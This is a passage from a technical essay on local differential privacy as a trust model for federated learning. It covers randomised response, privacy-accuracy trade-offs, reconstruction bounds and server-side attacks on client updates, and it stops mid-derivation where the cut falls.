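# Local differential privacy as a trust model for federated learning

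## Who sees the data in federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Phone keyboards are the standard example. A keyboard's maker wants it to predict the next word and fix typing errors, and the best training data for that is what people really type. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) observed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that people write chat messages quite differently from Wikipedia articles, so public text is a poor substitute. But what people type includes passwords and private messages, and a company that copied all of it to a data centre would hold a dangerous archive. The maker of a fitness tracker faces the same problem with heart rates and sleeping hours.

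McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed leaving the data on the devices that hold it. A central *server* coordinates these devices, called *clients*. Each client uses its own data to work out how the shared model should change, and sends the server only that change, the *update*. Google's keyboard, Gboard, was one of the company's earliest adopters of the method, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). With local differential privacy, the client also randomises the update before sending it, so whoever runs the server never sees the original. In 2018 researchers at Apple and Stanford University argued for building federated learning this way, basing their case on who sees what during training.

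### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described how Google ran these rounds on Android phones. A phone checks in with the server only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one time window. The server picks a few hundred and tells the rest to come back later. It sends each chosen phone the current model and a plan that specifies the computation to run. The phone trains the model on examples in its own storage and sends back the result. Once enough phones have reported, the server averages the results into a new shared model, and the next round starts from that model. If too few report in time, the server abandons the round.

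In symbols, let $w_t$ be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at the start of round $t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples. It starts from $w_t$ and takes repeated small steps that reduce the model's error on its own data,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $b$ is a small batch of its examples, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the error on that batch, and $\eta$ is the step size. It finishes with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then computes

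$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold between them, so a heavy typist counts for more than a light one. The server already knows $w_t$, so receiving the new parameters and receiving the change come to the same thing.

The typed text stays on the phone. The phone sends the server an update, which in Google's system ranged from kilobytes to tens of megabytes, and some log entries about the phone model, the length of the training run and any errors. Encryption protects the update in transit, but the server can read it, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must still place some trust in the server. Part of Google's answer in 2019 was to have its server combine updates in memory and write nothing to permanent storage until it had aggregated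 them, though phone owners had no way to check that it did so.

Calling a system "federated" no longer guarantees that raw data stays on the client. The definition that researchers agreed on in 2019 required this. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) replaced that requirement with one about clients' control over their data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for the Gboard keyboard in which phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, for processing inside isolated server hardware.

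### Central and local differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of a randomised procedure. Roughly, it requires that whatever comes out of the procedure would have been almost as likely to come out if one person's data had been different. Formally, a procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

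$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ mainly determines how strong the guarantee is. The term $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure, and it is zero in the pure version of the definition. Suppose an observer initially thinks $D$ and $D'$ are equally likely. Under the pure version with $\varepsilon = 0$, the output leaves those even odds unchanged. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no output can push them beyond about 2.7 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is nearly 3,000 to 1, so the guarantee is very weak.

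In the *central* version, $D$ is everybody's data, and a trusted party runs $M$ on it. In federated learning that party is usually the server, which receives clean updates, combines them, adds noise, and releases the noisy model. The guarantee protects people against anyone who sees the released model, but not against the server, which has already seen the clean updates. Google trained Gboard models this way, with what Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* calls "a trusted server". Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than thirty such models had been deployed with $\varepsilon$ between roughly 1 and 13.7, all on the assumption that the server honestly added the noise.

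In the *local* version each device runs its own randomiser $R$ on its own input $x$. The requirement, in the pure form, is that for any two possible inputs $x$ and $x'$, and every set $S$ of possible messages,

$$\Pr[R(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[R(x') \in S].$$

Local differential privacy uses almost the same formula as the central version, but it compares any two values that one person might have sent, however different, rather than two datasets that differ in one entry. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* that the local definition is the central one applied to datasets with a single record, since any two such datasets differ in one entry.

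Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its message before sending it, so clean data exists only on the device. The privacy guarantee holds even if the server's operator is curious or hostile, because no later computation on a noisy message can weaken it. Desfontaines notes in *Local vs. central differential privacy* that the operator could in theory publish every message it had collected. However, each message needs enough noise to hide its sender without relying on other users' messages, so useful results take many more users. Users must still trust whoever writes the randomiser that adds the noise, and on a commercial phone that is often the company that runs the server.

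### A coin as a randomiser

The simplest randomiser is a coin, as used in *randomised response*. An interviewer asks a respondent, for example, whether she has ever taken illegal drugs. The respondent tosses a coin where the interviewer cannot see it. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will say it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the procedure satisfies local differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \log 3$, or about 1.1 (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*). A "yes" is evidence about the respondent's true answer but never proof, because the coin may have produced it.

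The interviewer, meanwhile, can still learn about the population. If $c$ of $n$ respondents say "yes", the estimate of the true number is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c\,(e^{\varepsilon}+1) - n}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

If the true answer is yes for 2,000 of 10,000 respondents, about 1,500 of them will say yes, and so will about 2,000 of the other 8,000. With 3,500 yeses, the formula returns $(3{,}500 \times 4 - 10{,}000)/2 = 2{,}000$. The results of the coin flips vary, so the estimate has a standard error of about 87. With 100 respondents and 20 true yeses, the standard error is about 9, nearly half the true count.

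A model update consists of numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, but a device can randomize numbers too. For a number $x$ between −1 and 1, again with $\varepsilon = \log 3$, the device can report +2 with probability $1/2 + x/4$ and −2 otherwise. A device holding 0.4 reports +2 60% of the time. Each report is far from the true value, but on average the reports equal 0.4. Fu and colleagues list this method as Duchi's mechanism, after the statistician John Duchi.

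Inputs with more possible values make $\varepsilon$ harder to interpret. Cyffers gives the example of a person choosing among 3,790 emoji. At $\varepsilon = \log 3$, randomised response would return a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To return the right one three times in four, as the coin does, it needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.3. For an observer who starts with no idea which emoji the person chose, the report is then about as revealing as the coin. But an observer who has already narrowed the choice to two can become almost certain, because the report can favour one of them by more than 11,000 to 1. Whether a large $\varepsilon$ protects anybody therefore depends on what the observer already knows.

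### From surveys to phones

Randomised response is much older than differential privacy. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys, where respondents were dodging awkward questions or lying. Half a century later, Blair, Imai and Zhou's *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method.

Computer scientists came to the idea from data mining. Evfimievski's *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* described many clients with personal information and one server interested only in the aggregate, much as in federated learning. Noise could protect people on average and still fail some of them, because an analyst who knew how the data was distributed might become confident that particular randomised records had a particular property. Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) devised a condition they called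 "amplification", which limits such breaches without any knowledge of the distribution. The local definition above doesn't depend on the distribution either, since it holds for every pair of inputs, however common or rare.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, in work first published in 2008, set out the local model within the theory of differential privacy and studied what an analyst could learn under it. Later authors usually cite them for the definition. In 2013, Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright described how much accuracy statistical estimation must lose under local privacy. Duchi and others brought the model to federated learning in 2018.

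### The 2018 argument for the local version

In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues at Apple note that keeping raw data on the device is not enough to protect it, because updates can expose it. They argue that central differential privacy does not solve this, since it requires trusting an analyst who has "essentially unfettered access to a user's data". They also consider cryptographic protocols that would hide individual updates from the server, but judge that the extra communication may be unrealistic for phones and watches. They therefore have each device add noise to its update before sending it.

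The paper claims that local privacy makes it easier to comply with regulation, reduces the risks of holding private data, such as hacking, and makes the protection of users more transparent. All three benefits are supposed to follow from the fact that unprotected private data never leaves the device. The paper makes these claims in a single sentence and gives no evidence for them. They are plausible, but each depends on something outside the mathematics.

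Adding noise on each device may reduce a company's legal duties very little if regulators still count a noisy update as personal data. It greatly reduces what a thief could steal when the alternative is a company that keeps everyone's raw data in one place. The benefit is smaller when the alternative is a server that discards each update once it has aggregated it, as Bonawitz and colleagues described. Without local noise, though, an intruder who watched that server at work could still read clean updates as they arrived.

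One advantage for transparency is that the randomiser runs on hardware the user owns. Daly and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that owners of phones in Google's earlier system could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on the device, but could not verify what ran on the server. This favours putting the protection on the device, but it does not show that anyone inspects the software or that users would understand what they found.

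Bhowmick and colleagues argued for large values of $\varepsilon$ because small ones made it too hard to train the large models they cared about. They granted that the standard reading of the definition makes such a guarantee "almost vacuous", but defended it by distinguishing two attackers. One is a powerful outsider who sees the finished model and may know a lot about individuals. Against this attacker they wanted a small $\varepsilon$, which a layer of central differential privacy could provide. The other is a "curious onlooker", such as an employee of the company, who sees individual messages but has little prior information about the people behind them. Against the onlooker they aimed only to prevent accurate reconstruction of the data. The local layer is therefore meant for a fairly uninformed observer, although the paper opens with an analyst whom users may not trust at all. As in the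 emoji case, a large $\varepsilon$ can leave an observer who knows little about the people involved guessing, but a well-informed one nearly certain.

### Two meanings of "local"

Inconsistent terminology makes it harder to test these claims against published experiments. Some authors use "local" for the guarantee defined above, while others use it for any scheme in which the client adds the noise, regardless of what the noise protects or against whom.

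*Accelerating Differentially Private Federated Learning via Adaptive Extrapolation* (2025) uses the strict sense. It assumes no trusted server, and its guarantee protects a client's whole dataset against attackers who can see the client's updates. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) also defines "local differential privacy", but compares only *neighbouring* datasets on the same client. If neighbours differ by one record, as they usually do, the guarantee hides one record. For a keyboard, it can hide whether someone typed a particular sentence, but a habit that runs through thousands of sentences may still show.

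OpenDP, a project that builds open-source tools for differential privacy, gives the example of a taxi dataset in which one person can take up to ten trips. If the guarantee protects single trips instead of whole people, the same statistics can be released at the same $\varepsilon$ with a tenth of the noise. Two papers can therefore report the same $\varepsilon$ for very different levels of protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) separates two choices: first whether privacy is central, local or something in between, and then what unit it protects.

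Protecting single records is sometimes the right aim. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) considers hospitals that train a model together. Each patient trusts her own hospital but not the server or the other hospitals, so everything a hospital sends must protect each patient's record. The paper calls this guarantee inter-silo record-level differential privacy and notes that it reduces to local privacy only when each client holds a single record. Record-level protection is less suitable for a phone, which holds thousands of records, all about its owner.

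Noise added on the device can also be too weak to protect the device's own message. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes a scheme in which each participant adds a little noise, and only the total is enough to protect the final model. With 100 clients, the standard deviation of each client's noise is a tenth of the total's. Fu and colleagues class such schemes by the guarantee on the aggregate, because the schemes were never meant to protect individual messages strongly. A server that can read individual messages therefore learns far more than the $\varepsilon$ for the total suggests.

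*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of the looser usage. Its subtitle includes the phrase "Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy", and each client adds noise to selected layers of its neural network before uploading it. In discussing earlier work, Li, Gui and colleagues credit local noise with preventing the server from analysing clients' models, but they assume a "fully trusted" server in their own threat model. The attacker is another client, who receives the shared model and tries to reconstruct other people's data from it. The neighbouring datasets in their definition differ by one sample.

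The method follows that assumption. Clients upload layers with small weights without adding noise, on the reasoning that those layers are of little use to an attacker. This would not meet the strict definition. A layer without noise depends on the client's data, so a server could often tell two possible datasets apart from that layer alone, however much noise the client added to the rest. The accuracy that Li and colleagues report is for a setting where everyone trusts the server, and Bhowmick and colleagues wanted to remove the need for that trust.

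## Theory: what local privacy guarantees and what it costs

Local differential privacy in the strict sense limits what the analyst running the server can conclude about any one sender, even if the analyst keeps every message for ever, knows exactly how the randomiser works and has unlimited computing power. With a tight limit, though, the analyst may need hundreds or thousands of times as many users to learn the same thing.

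### Odds and guesses

Suppose the analyst has narrowed one person's data down to two possibilities, $x$ and $x'$, and already has a view on which is likelier. When the message $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

$$\frac{\Pr[x \mid z]}{\Pr[x' \mid z]} = \frac{\Pr[R(x)=z]}{\Pr[R(x')=z]} \cdot \frac{\Pr[x]}{\Pr[x']} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \frac{\Pr[x]}{\Pr[x']}.$$

The definition caps the ratio of message probabilities at $e^{\varepsilon}$. Swapping $x$ and $x'$ shows that the ratio is also at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$. So one message can multiply or divide her odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever those odds were and however she arrived at them.

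The cap limits how much her odds can change, so her final belief also depends on her initial one. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a particular user is pregnant. A single message can raise that to at most 0.27% with $\varepsilon = 1$, and to at most 75% with $\varepsilon = 8$.

The same definition limits how well she can guess. Let her start with even odds and name either $x$ or $x'$ after reading the message. Write $\alpha$ for the chance that she says $x$ when the truth is $x'$, and $\beta$ for the chance of the opposite mistake. Applying the definition to the set of messages that make her say $x$ gives $1 - \beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha$. Applying it to the remaining messages gives $1 - \alpha \le e^{\varepsilon}\beta$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

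$$\frac{\alpha + \beta}{2} \ge \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The left side is her average error, which is at least 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at least 0.03%, or one mistake in 3,000, at $\varepsilon = 8$. Randomised response meets this bound exactly. If the phone reports the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the analyst's best strategy is to accept the report, and her error rate is the probability that the report is false. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that deep-learning practitioners often settle for any $\varepsilon$ below 10, and that at about 10 an attacker's accuracy can in theory exceed 99%.

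### Theft, seizure and repeated reports

The definition also implies that no later computation can weaken the guarantee. Let $g$ be any computation on the messages, such as sorting them, training a model on them, or matching them against a marketing database. The output of $g$ is in a set $T$ exactly when the original message is in the set of messages that $g$ maps into $T$. The definition covers every set of messages, including this one, so the guarantee holds for the output of $g$ with the same $\varepsilon$.

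A thief who copies the server's archive, or a court that seizes it, gets the messages the analyst already had, so the same cap applies to them. Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation*, list subpoenas alongside hacking among the risks that local privacy helps companies avoid. This holds only if the device keeps its coin tosses secret, since anyone who knew them could undo the noise. Local privacy also doesn't protect the clean data still on the phone. A thief who knows the victim personally may end up much surer about the victim's data than the analyst did, because the thief starts from different odds.

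More messages from the same person weaken the guarantee. If a phone draws fresh noise for each report, the probability ratios multiply, so the $\varepsilon$ values add. Thirty daily reports at $\varepsilon = 2$ have a total bound of $\varepsilon = 60$ and can move the odds by a factor of $(e^2)^{30} = e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$.

This is close to what happens to someone whose true answer never changes. Under randomised response at $\varepsilon = 2$, a single report is false 12% of the time, but an analyst who takes the majority of thirty reports is wrong about once in five million times. Subtler accounting rules allow a small probability of failure, $\delta$, and their total grows more slowly than the simple sum when each $\varepsilon$ is small. They barely help here, because all thirty reports are truthful about 2% of the time, and the odds then move by the full factor of $e^{60}$. Someone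 whose answer changes daily loses less privacy, because each report is about a different fact.

One defence is for the phone to limit its own total privacy loss. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022) describes an Apple design in which the device keeps a privacy budget that covers everything it sends. The analyst gets less data as a result, because a phone that has used up its budget must stop reporting.

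### What local privacy never hides

Local privacy still allows a company to learn facts about the population, which is the purpose of collecting the messages. Suppose a company learns from a million noisy reports that people who type at three in the morning usually have insomnia. It can then infer that a customer who types at that hour probably has insomnia, even if she never sent a report. The value of $\varepsilon$ limits only what the company learns from a person's own message.

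The definition also does not hide that a device took part. It compares the messages a person might send given different data, and a message arrives in either case. McMillan and colleagues call this the replacement model. They also mention a slightly weaker alternative, the deletion model, which compares a person's report with one made without that person's data. Under either model, the server can tell which devices sent a report. To hide participation, devices with nothing to report would have to send messages that looked like everyone else's.

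This matters when taking part is itself informative, as with an app used only by people with diabetes. The 2018 proposal by Bhowmick and colleagues includes a milder case. For models trained on typed text, they recommend that a phone contribute only once its owner has typed enough text with enough variety, so a message from a phone reveals that its owner types a good deal.

### The price of a count

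Take a company that wants to know how many of 1,000,000 phones have some feature switched on, with $\varepsilon = 1$. Under randomised response each phone tells the truth 73% of the time, and the server corrects the total with the formula given earlier for the coin. The correction removes the bias but magnifies the randomness. Each phone adds

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2} \approx 0.92$$

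to the variance of the corrected count. A million phones add about 920,000, and the square root of that is a standard error of about 960.

A trusted server would count exactly and then add noise once, usually drawn from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale $1/\varepsilon$. This much noise is enough because changing one person's data changes the count by at most one. The standard error is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$, nearly 700 times smaller than the local error. With four million phones, the local error would double, while the central error would stay at 1.4.

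Whether 960 is a lot depends on the count. If 200,000 phones have the feature on, it is an error of half a per cent, which few companies would mind. If 500 phones do, the server cannot tell that number from zero. Local privacy therefore suits questions about common behaviour among very large numbers of users. Raising $\varepsilon$ brings the error down quickly, at a price in protection:

| $\varepsilon$ | Most one message can multiply the odds | Least error in a guess between two inputs | Standard error of the count, local | Standard error of the count, central |
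|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% | 960 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% | 425 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 55 | 1.8% | 138 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.03% | 18 | 0.18 |

### The price of learning many numbers

A model update may contain millions of numbers, whereas a count is only one. Suppose the server wants the averages of $d$ quantities, and each phone holds a value for each of them. The phone can't simply randomise each value at $\varepsilon = 1$, because by composition the whole message would then have a privacy loss of $\varepsilon = d$.

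*Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) describes an easy way to stay within a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is a whole number no larger than $d$, each phone picks $\varepsilon$ of the $d$ quantities at random and sends a randomised answer about each at a privacy level of 1. The server then receives answers about any one quantity from only $n\varepsilon/d$ of the $n$ phones. With a million phones, 1,000 quantities and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 1,000 phones per quantity.

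No cleverer scheme can escape this penalty in general. For $d$ yes-or-no traits that vary independently, Duchi and Rogers proved that the total squared error of any locally private method is, in the worst case, at least

$$c \cdot \max\left\{\frac{d^2}{n \min(\varepsilon, \varepsilon^2)},\; \frac{d}{n}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. Without privacy the error is of order $d/n$. The server therefore needs about $d/\min(\varepsilon, \varepsilon^2)$ times as many phones to do equally well, until $\varepsilon$ reaches $d$ and the penalty disappears. The square matters when $\varepsilon$ is below 1, and the count shows where it comes from: for small $\varepsilon$, each phone adds roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ to the variance. Since the theorem leaves $c$ unspecified, these figures are orders of magnitude.

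The proof treats privacy as a limit on communication. A message that satisfies local privacy can carry only about $\min(\varepsilon, \varepsilon^2)$ bits of information about its sender's data, however long it is. To estimate $d$ unrelated quantities as accurately as it could from the raw data, the server needs about $d$ bits from each phone. Duchi and Rogers then apply existing theorems about networks of machines that can each send only a few bits. Those theorems allow any amount of back-and-forth, so the server can't fundamentally improve its accuracy by questioning phones over many rounds and basing each question on earlier answers. Several relaxed definitions of privacy do not help either.

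This penalty depends on the values being unrelated, however. Duchi and Rogers give an example in which one hidden bit determines all $d$ values on a phone, in a pattern the server already knows. The phone need only randomise that bit, and the penalty no longer grows with $d$. In another example, all but one of the $d$ averages are zero. Given enough phones, the server can use half of them to find the exception and the other half to measure it, which also removes the dependence on $d$. Duchi and Rogers call both cases artificial and regard the use of such structure as a major open question. But the examples show that a neural network with a million parameters need not require a million times as much data. The theorem rules out a general remedy, though it still allows methods that exploit structure in a particular set of updates.

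### Why easy problems stay hard

A worst-case theorem may overstate the difficulty of ordinary problems, many of which are easy. Duchi and Ruan found that local privacy removes most of the advantage of an easy problem, at least when $\varepsilon$ is small.

If the million phones in the earlier count are a random sample from a larger population, sampling alone gives a count without privacy noise a standard error of 400 when one phone in five has the feature on. The standard error falls to 32 when one phone in a thousand does, because nearly every phone gives the same answer. Local privacy adds noise with a standard error of 960 in both cases.

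The reason is that phones with the feature off must sometimes report yes too. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a thousand phones with the feature on send about 730 truthful yeses, while the other 999,000 send about 269,000 false ones. Even when the feature is rare, the rate of false yeses can't be lowered, because a yes would then expose the few users who have it. Duchi and Ruan proved that for any randomiser with the same privacy guarantee, the squared error in the estimated proportion is at least of order $1/(n\varepsilon^2)$, whatever the true proportion.

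They found the same thing for the small problem of predicting a label $y$ from a single input $x$, where each is either $+1$ or $-1$. A parameter $\theta$ sets how strongly $x$ determines $y$. At $\theta = 0$, $x$ is useless for predicting $y$, and at $\theta = 5$ it predicts $y$ correctly 99.3% of the time. Over that range, the error in the probabilities estimated from clean data falls to about a sixth of its starting value, but the lower bound on the error of private methods, with a million phones and $\varepsilon = 1$, stays the same.

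Bhowmick and colleagues explain the general pattern for model training. Each person's data shifts the fitted model slightly. In an easy problem most of these shifts are small, so a few unusual people hardly affect the result. Local noise, however, has to make any possible shift look like any other, including the largest, so the amount of noise depends on what a person's data could have been, not on what it is. A central server can hide each person's data in an average to which that person contributes very little, but a phone has to add its noise before any averaging takes place.

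### Settling for protection against reconstruction

Small $\varepsilon$ thus makes large models very hard to train, so Bhowmick and colleagues aimed only to stop a poorly informed onlooker from reconstructing the data accurately. They use a short lemma to argue that a large $\varepsilon$ can do this. Suppose that, before any message arrives, any guess about the data has probability at most $p$ of being close enough to count as a success. After a message from an $\varepsilon$-private randomiser, any guess succeeds with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p$. This is because the message can raise the probability of each candidate by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the total probability of the candidates close enough to the guess grows by at most the same factor.

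For instance, if phone owners chose six-digit codes at random, a guess would succeed one time in a million. One message at $\varepsilon = 8$ could raise that chance to at most 0.3%. At $\varepsilon = 14$ the lemma's limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the chance of a correct guess.

High-dimensional data leaves much more room. Bhowmick and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a rough version of a photograph, made up of $k$ numbers describing its broad shapes. They ignore overall brightness by scaling the list of numbers to length 1, so that the target $V$ is a point on a sphere in $k$ dimensions. The attacker's guess $\hat v$ is another point on that sphere. Their result, in its simpler form, is

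$$\Pr\left[\lVert V - \hat v \rVert \le \sqrt{2-2a} \;\middle|\; z\right] \le \exp\left(\varepsilon + \rho - \frac{k a^2}{2}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy that counts as success, measured as the cosine of the angle between guess and target. A perfect match scores 1, and a blind guess typically scores 0. The bound holds for $a$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and for $k$ of at least 4. The attacker's prior knowledge is limited by $\rho$, which means that no region of the sphere may seem to the attacker more than $e^{\rho}$ times as likely as it would if all points were equally likely. When the attacker has no prior knowledge, $\rho$ is zero.

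With $k = 1{,}000$ and $a = 0.5$, the last term is 125. At $\varepsilon = 100$ and $\rho = 0$, the chance of success is therefore at most $e^{-25}$, or about $10^{-11}$, even though $\varepsilon = 100$ offers no protection by the ordinary reading of the definition. At $\varepsilon = 500$ the bound is $e^{375}$, which is far above 1 and so places no limit on the probability. A slightly sharper version in the same paper raises the $\varepsilon$ at which the bound reaches 1 from 125 to about 144, still far below 500.

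Even at $\varepsilon = 100$, the bound applies only to fairly good reconstructions, those with an accuracy of about 0.45 or higher. An attacker might still be able to recover a rougher one.

Typed text needs a different calculation, because some words are much more common than others and an attacker can guess "the" without seeing any message. Bhowmick and colleagues model this by assuming that a word's probability falls with its rank in the frequency table. They count an attack as successful if the guessed list is mostly right and covers enough of the words the person used. They advise pooling many words into each update and keeping $\varepsilon$ below a small fraction of the number pooled.

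### Attackers who know more, or want less

The weak point is $\rho$, because prior knowledge reduces the same margin that $\varepsilon$ does. In the photograph example, the margin at $\varepsilon = 100$ is 25. Suppose the attacker already knows the signs of 36 of the thousand numbers. That leaves only $1/2^{36}$ of the sphere possible, so $\rho$ is about 25 and the bound is close to 1. Those signs cover fewer than 4% of the numbers and would not by themselves produce a recognisable picture, but knowing them removes the guarantee. An employee who has seen the person's other photographs, or the room where they took this one, might well know that much.

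At the extreme, the attacker has only two candidates in mind, which is the problem from the start of this section. Suppose the attacker is already 73% sure of one candidate and, for every such pair, seeing the output never raises their average chance of success above 73%. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) shows that the procedure must then satisfy ordinary differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$. Extending protection against reconstruction to well-informed attackers therefore requires returning to a small $\varepsilon$.

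An ignorant attacker may also want much less than a whole photograph. Balle and colleagues point out that reading a car's number plate from a reconstructed image can violate someone's privacy even if the background is wrong. A plate has perhaps a hundred million possible values, so the lemma gives no protection once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18. For a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely either way, that threshold is 0.7, and beyond it only the testing bound applies.

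Even when $\varepsilon$ is too large for the bound to rule anything out, a private fact may still be well protected. Take the scheme in which a phone reports on $\varepsilon$ randomly chosen quantities, with 1,000 quantities and $\varepsilon = 100$. If the fact affects only one quantity, nine reports in ten contain nothing about it, and the tenth is wrong about it 27% of the time. Protection is much weaker at the same $\varepsilon$ if the attacker wants to distinguish two possible records that give opposite answers on every quantity. The report then contains a hundred independent clues, and going with the majority is wrong less than once in a million times. A company that relies on a large $\varepsilon$ therefore needs to say which facts its randomiser protects. Few of the facts people care about are confined to one number in an update; the language someone types in, for example, probably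 affects a great many.

Repeated reports give an attacker the same kind of opening. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that sorts possible messages into groups, such as emoji by skin tone or news sites by political leaning, and infers which group a person uses most. The attacker needs no prior information about that person. In simulations of Apple's system for collecting emoji and website data, with Apple's own settings, the attack did much better than guessing once it had enough reports. It worked best on people with strong and consistent preferences, and it could estimate which of its answers were likely to be right. This attacker is close to the uninformed employee that Bhowmick and colleagues had in mind, but it targets one coarse preference and has many reports from which to learn it.

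### Choosing the attacker

Later work supports the lemma and makes it more precise, but whether its central assumption holds is still a matter of judgement. Balle and colleagues proved a version for central privacy, against an attacker who knows every training record except one. They also tested this kind of attack on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. It recovered recognisable images from ordinary models but failed against models trained with central differential privacy, even when $\varepsilon$ was large and the models lost almost no accuracy.

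That result is encouraging for the general idea, but the attacker in the experiment saw only a finished model, trained on the missing image together with all the others. Under local privacy, the server sees a message computed from one person's data alone. Balle and colleagues describe recovering an image from a finished model as harder than recovering it from the gradients exchanged in federated learning. Their experiment therefore can't show that a large local $\varepsilon$ is safe.

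Kulynych and colleagues replaced the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ with a bound based on the full trade-off between an attacker's two kinds of mistake. For a procedure about which one knows only that it satisfies pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, an attack that would succeed with probability $p$ by guesswork succeeds with probability at most

$$\min\left\{e^{\varepsilon}p,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p)\right\}.$$

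Unlike the original lemma, the newer bound never exceeds 1. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers at $\varepsilon = 1$, the lemma gives a meaningless 136% and the newer bound gives 82%. The testing argument gives the true limit, 73%, and Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can be tightened for such questions.

The gain is larger when the exact noise distribution is known. For state-level results of the 2020 US census, published with $\varepsilon = 10.6$, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points over guesswork under a standard analysis. Kulynych and colleagues lower the worst case to 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the rise below 0.001 points. So $\varepsilon$ alone can greatly overstate the risk from a particular procedure. For randomised response, the worst case can't be lowered this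 way, because it already meets the testing bound exactly.

These later results also measure success averaged over people and messages, which can mislead when a fact is rare. Suppose a million people report whether they have that disease, using randomised response at $\varepsilon = 10.6$. About 100 have it, and almost all of them truthfully say yes. About 25 healthy people also say yes by chance. An attacker who believes every yes finds nearly all the patients and is right about four in five of the people who said yes. But this attacker makes only 75 fewer mistakes than one who assumes everyone is healthy, so accuracy improves by less than 0.01 percentage points. Bhowmick and colleagues' definition is stricter here because it has to hold for every message that might arrive, including a yes from one of the 100 patients.

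All these bounds require someone to choose a starting value for the attacker's chance of success. Kulynych and colleagues suggest basing it on a realistic attacker. To guess a patient's HIV status, a marketer might use how common HIV is in the population, while a journalist might look up the patient's demographic details. They warn that an unrealistically low starting value could turn the calculation into "privacy theater". The warning applies to the 2018 argument because the company that runs the server may already hold a customer's name, location and purchases, and its employees may know the customer personally. If the company also chooses $\rho$, its customers are trusting it to be honest about how much it knows.

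The observer in that argument also only reads messages. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) studies a malicious server that alters the model it sends so that a client's reply shows whether its data includes a particular record. Local noise stops this attack only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and in the paper's experiments that much noise badly damaged the model.

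## Attack experiments: what a server can recover from unprotected updates

Keeping raw data on the device does not reliably prevent the server from recovering it. The server can calculate a client's exact records from a single update with some models, but with others, including most of the modern image classifiers researchers have attacked, the standard method returns little but noise if the server has not tampered with the model. How much the server can recover depends mainly on how the network processes its input and whether the server tampers with the network.

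### Reading a record off the gradient

Bhowmick and colleagues begin their case for local privacy with the simplest leak. A generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, uses a record $x$ only through a weighted sum $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ of its entries. The model's error on that record therefore has the form $\phi(\langle \theta, x \rangle, y)$, where $y$ is the true outcome, and the chain rule gives

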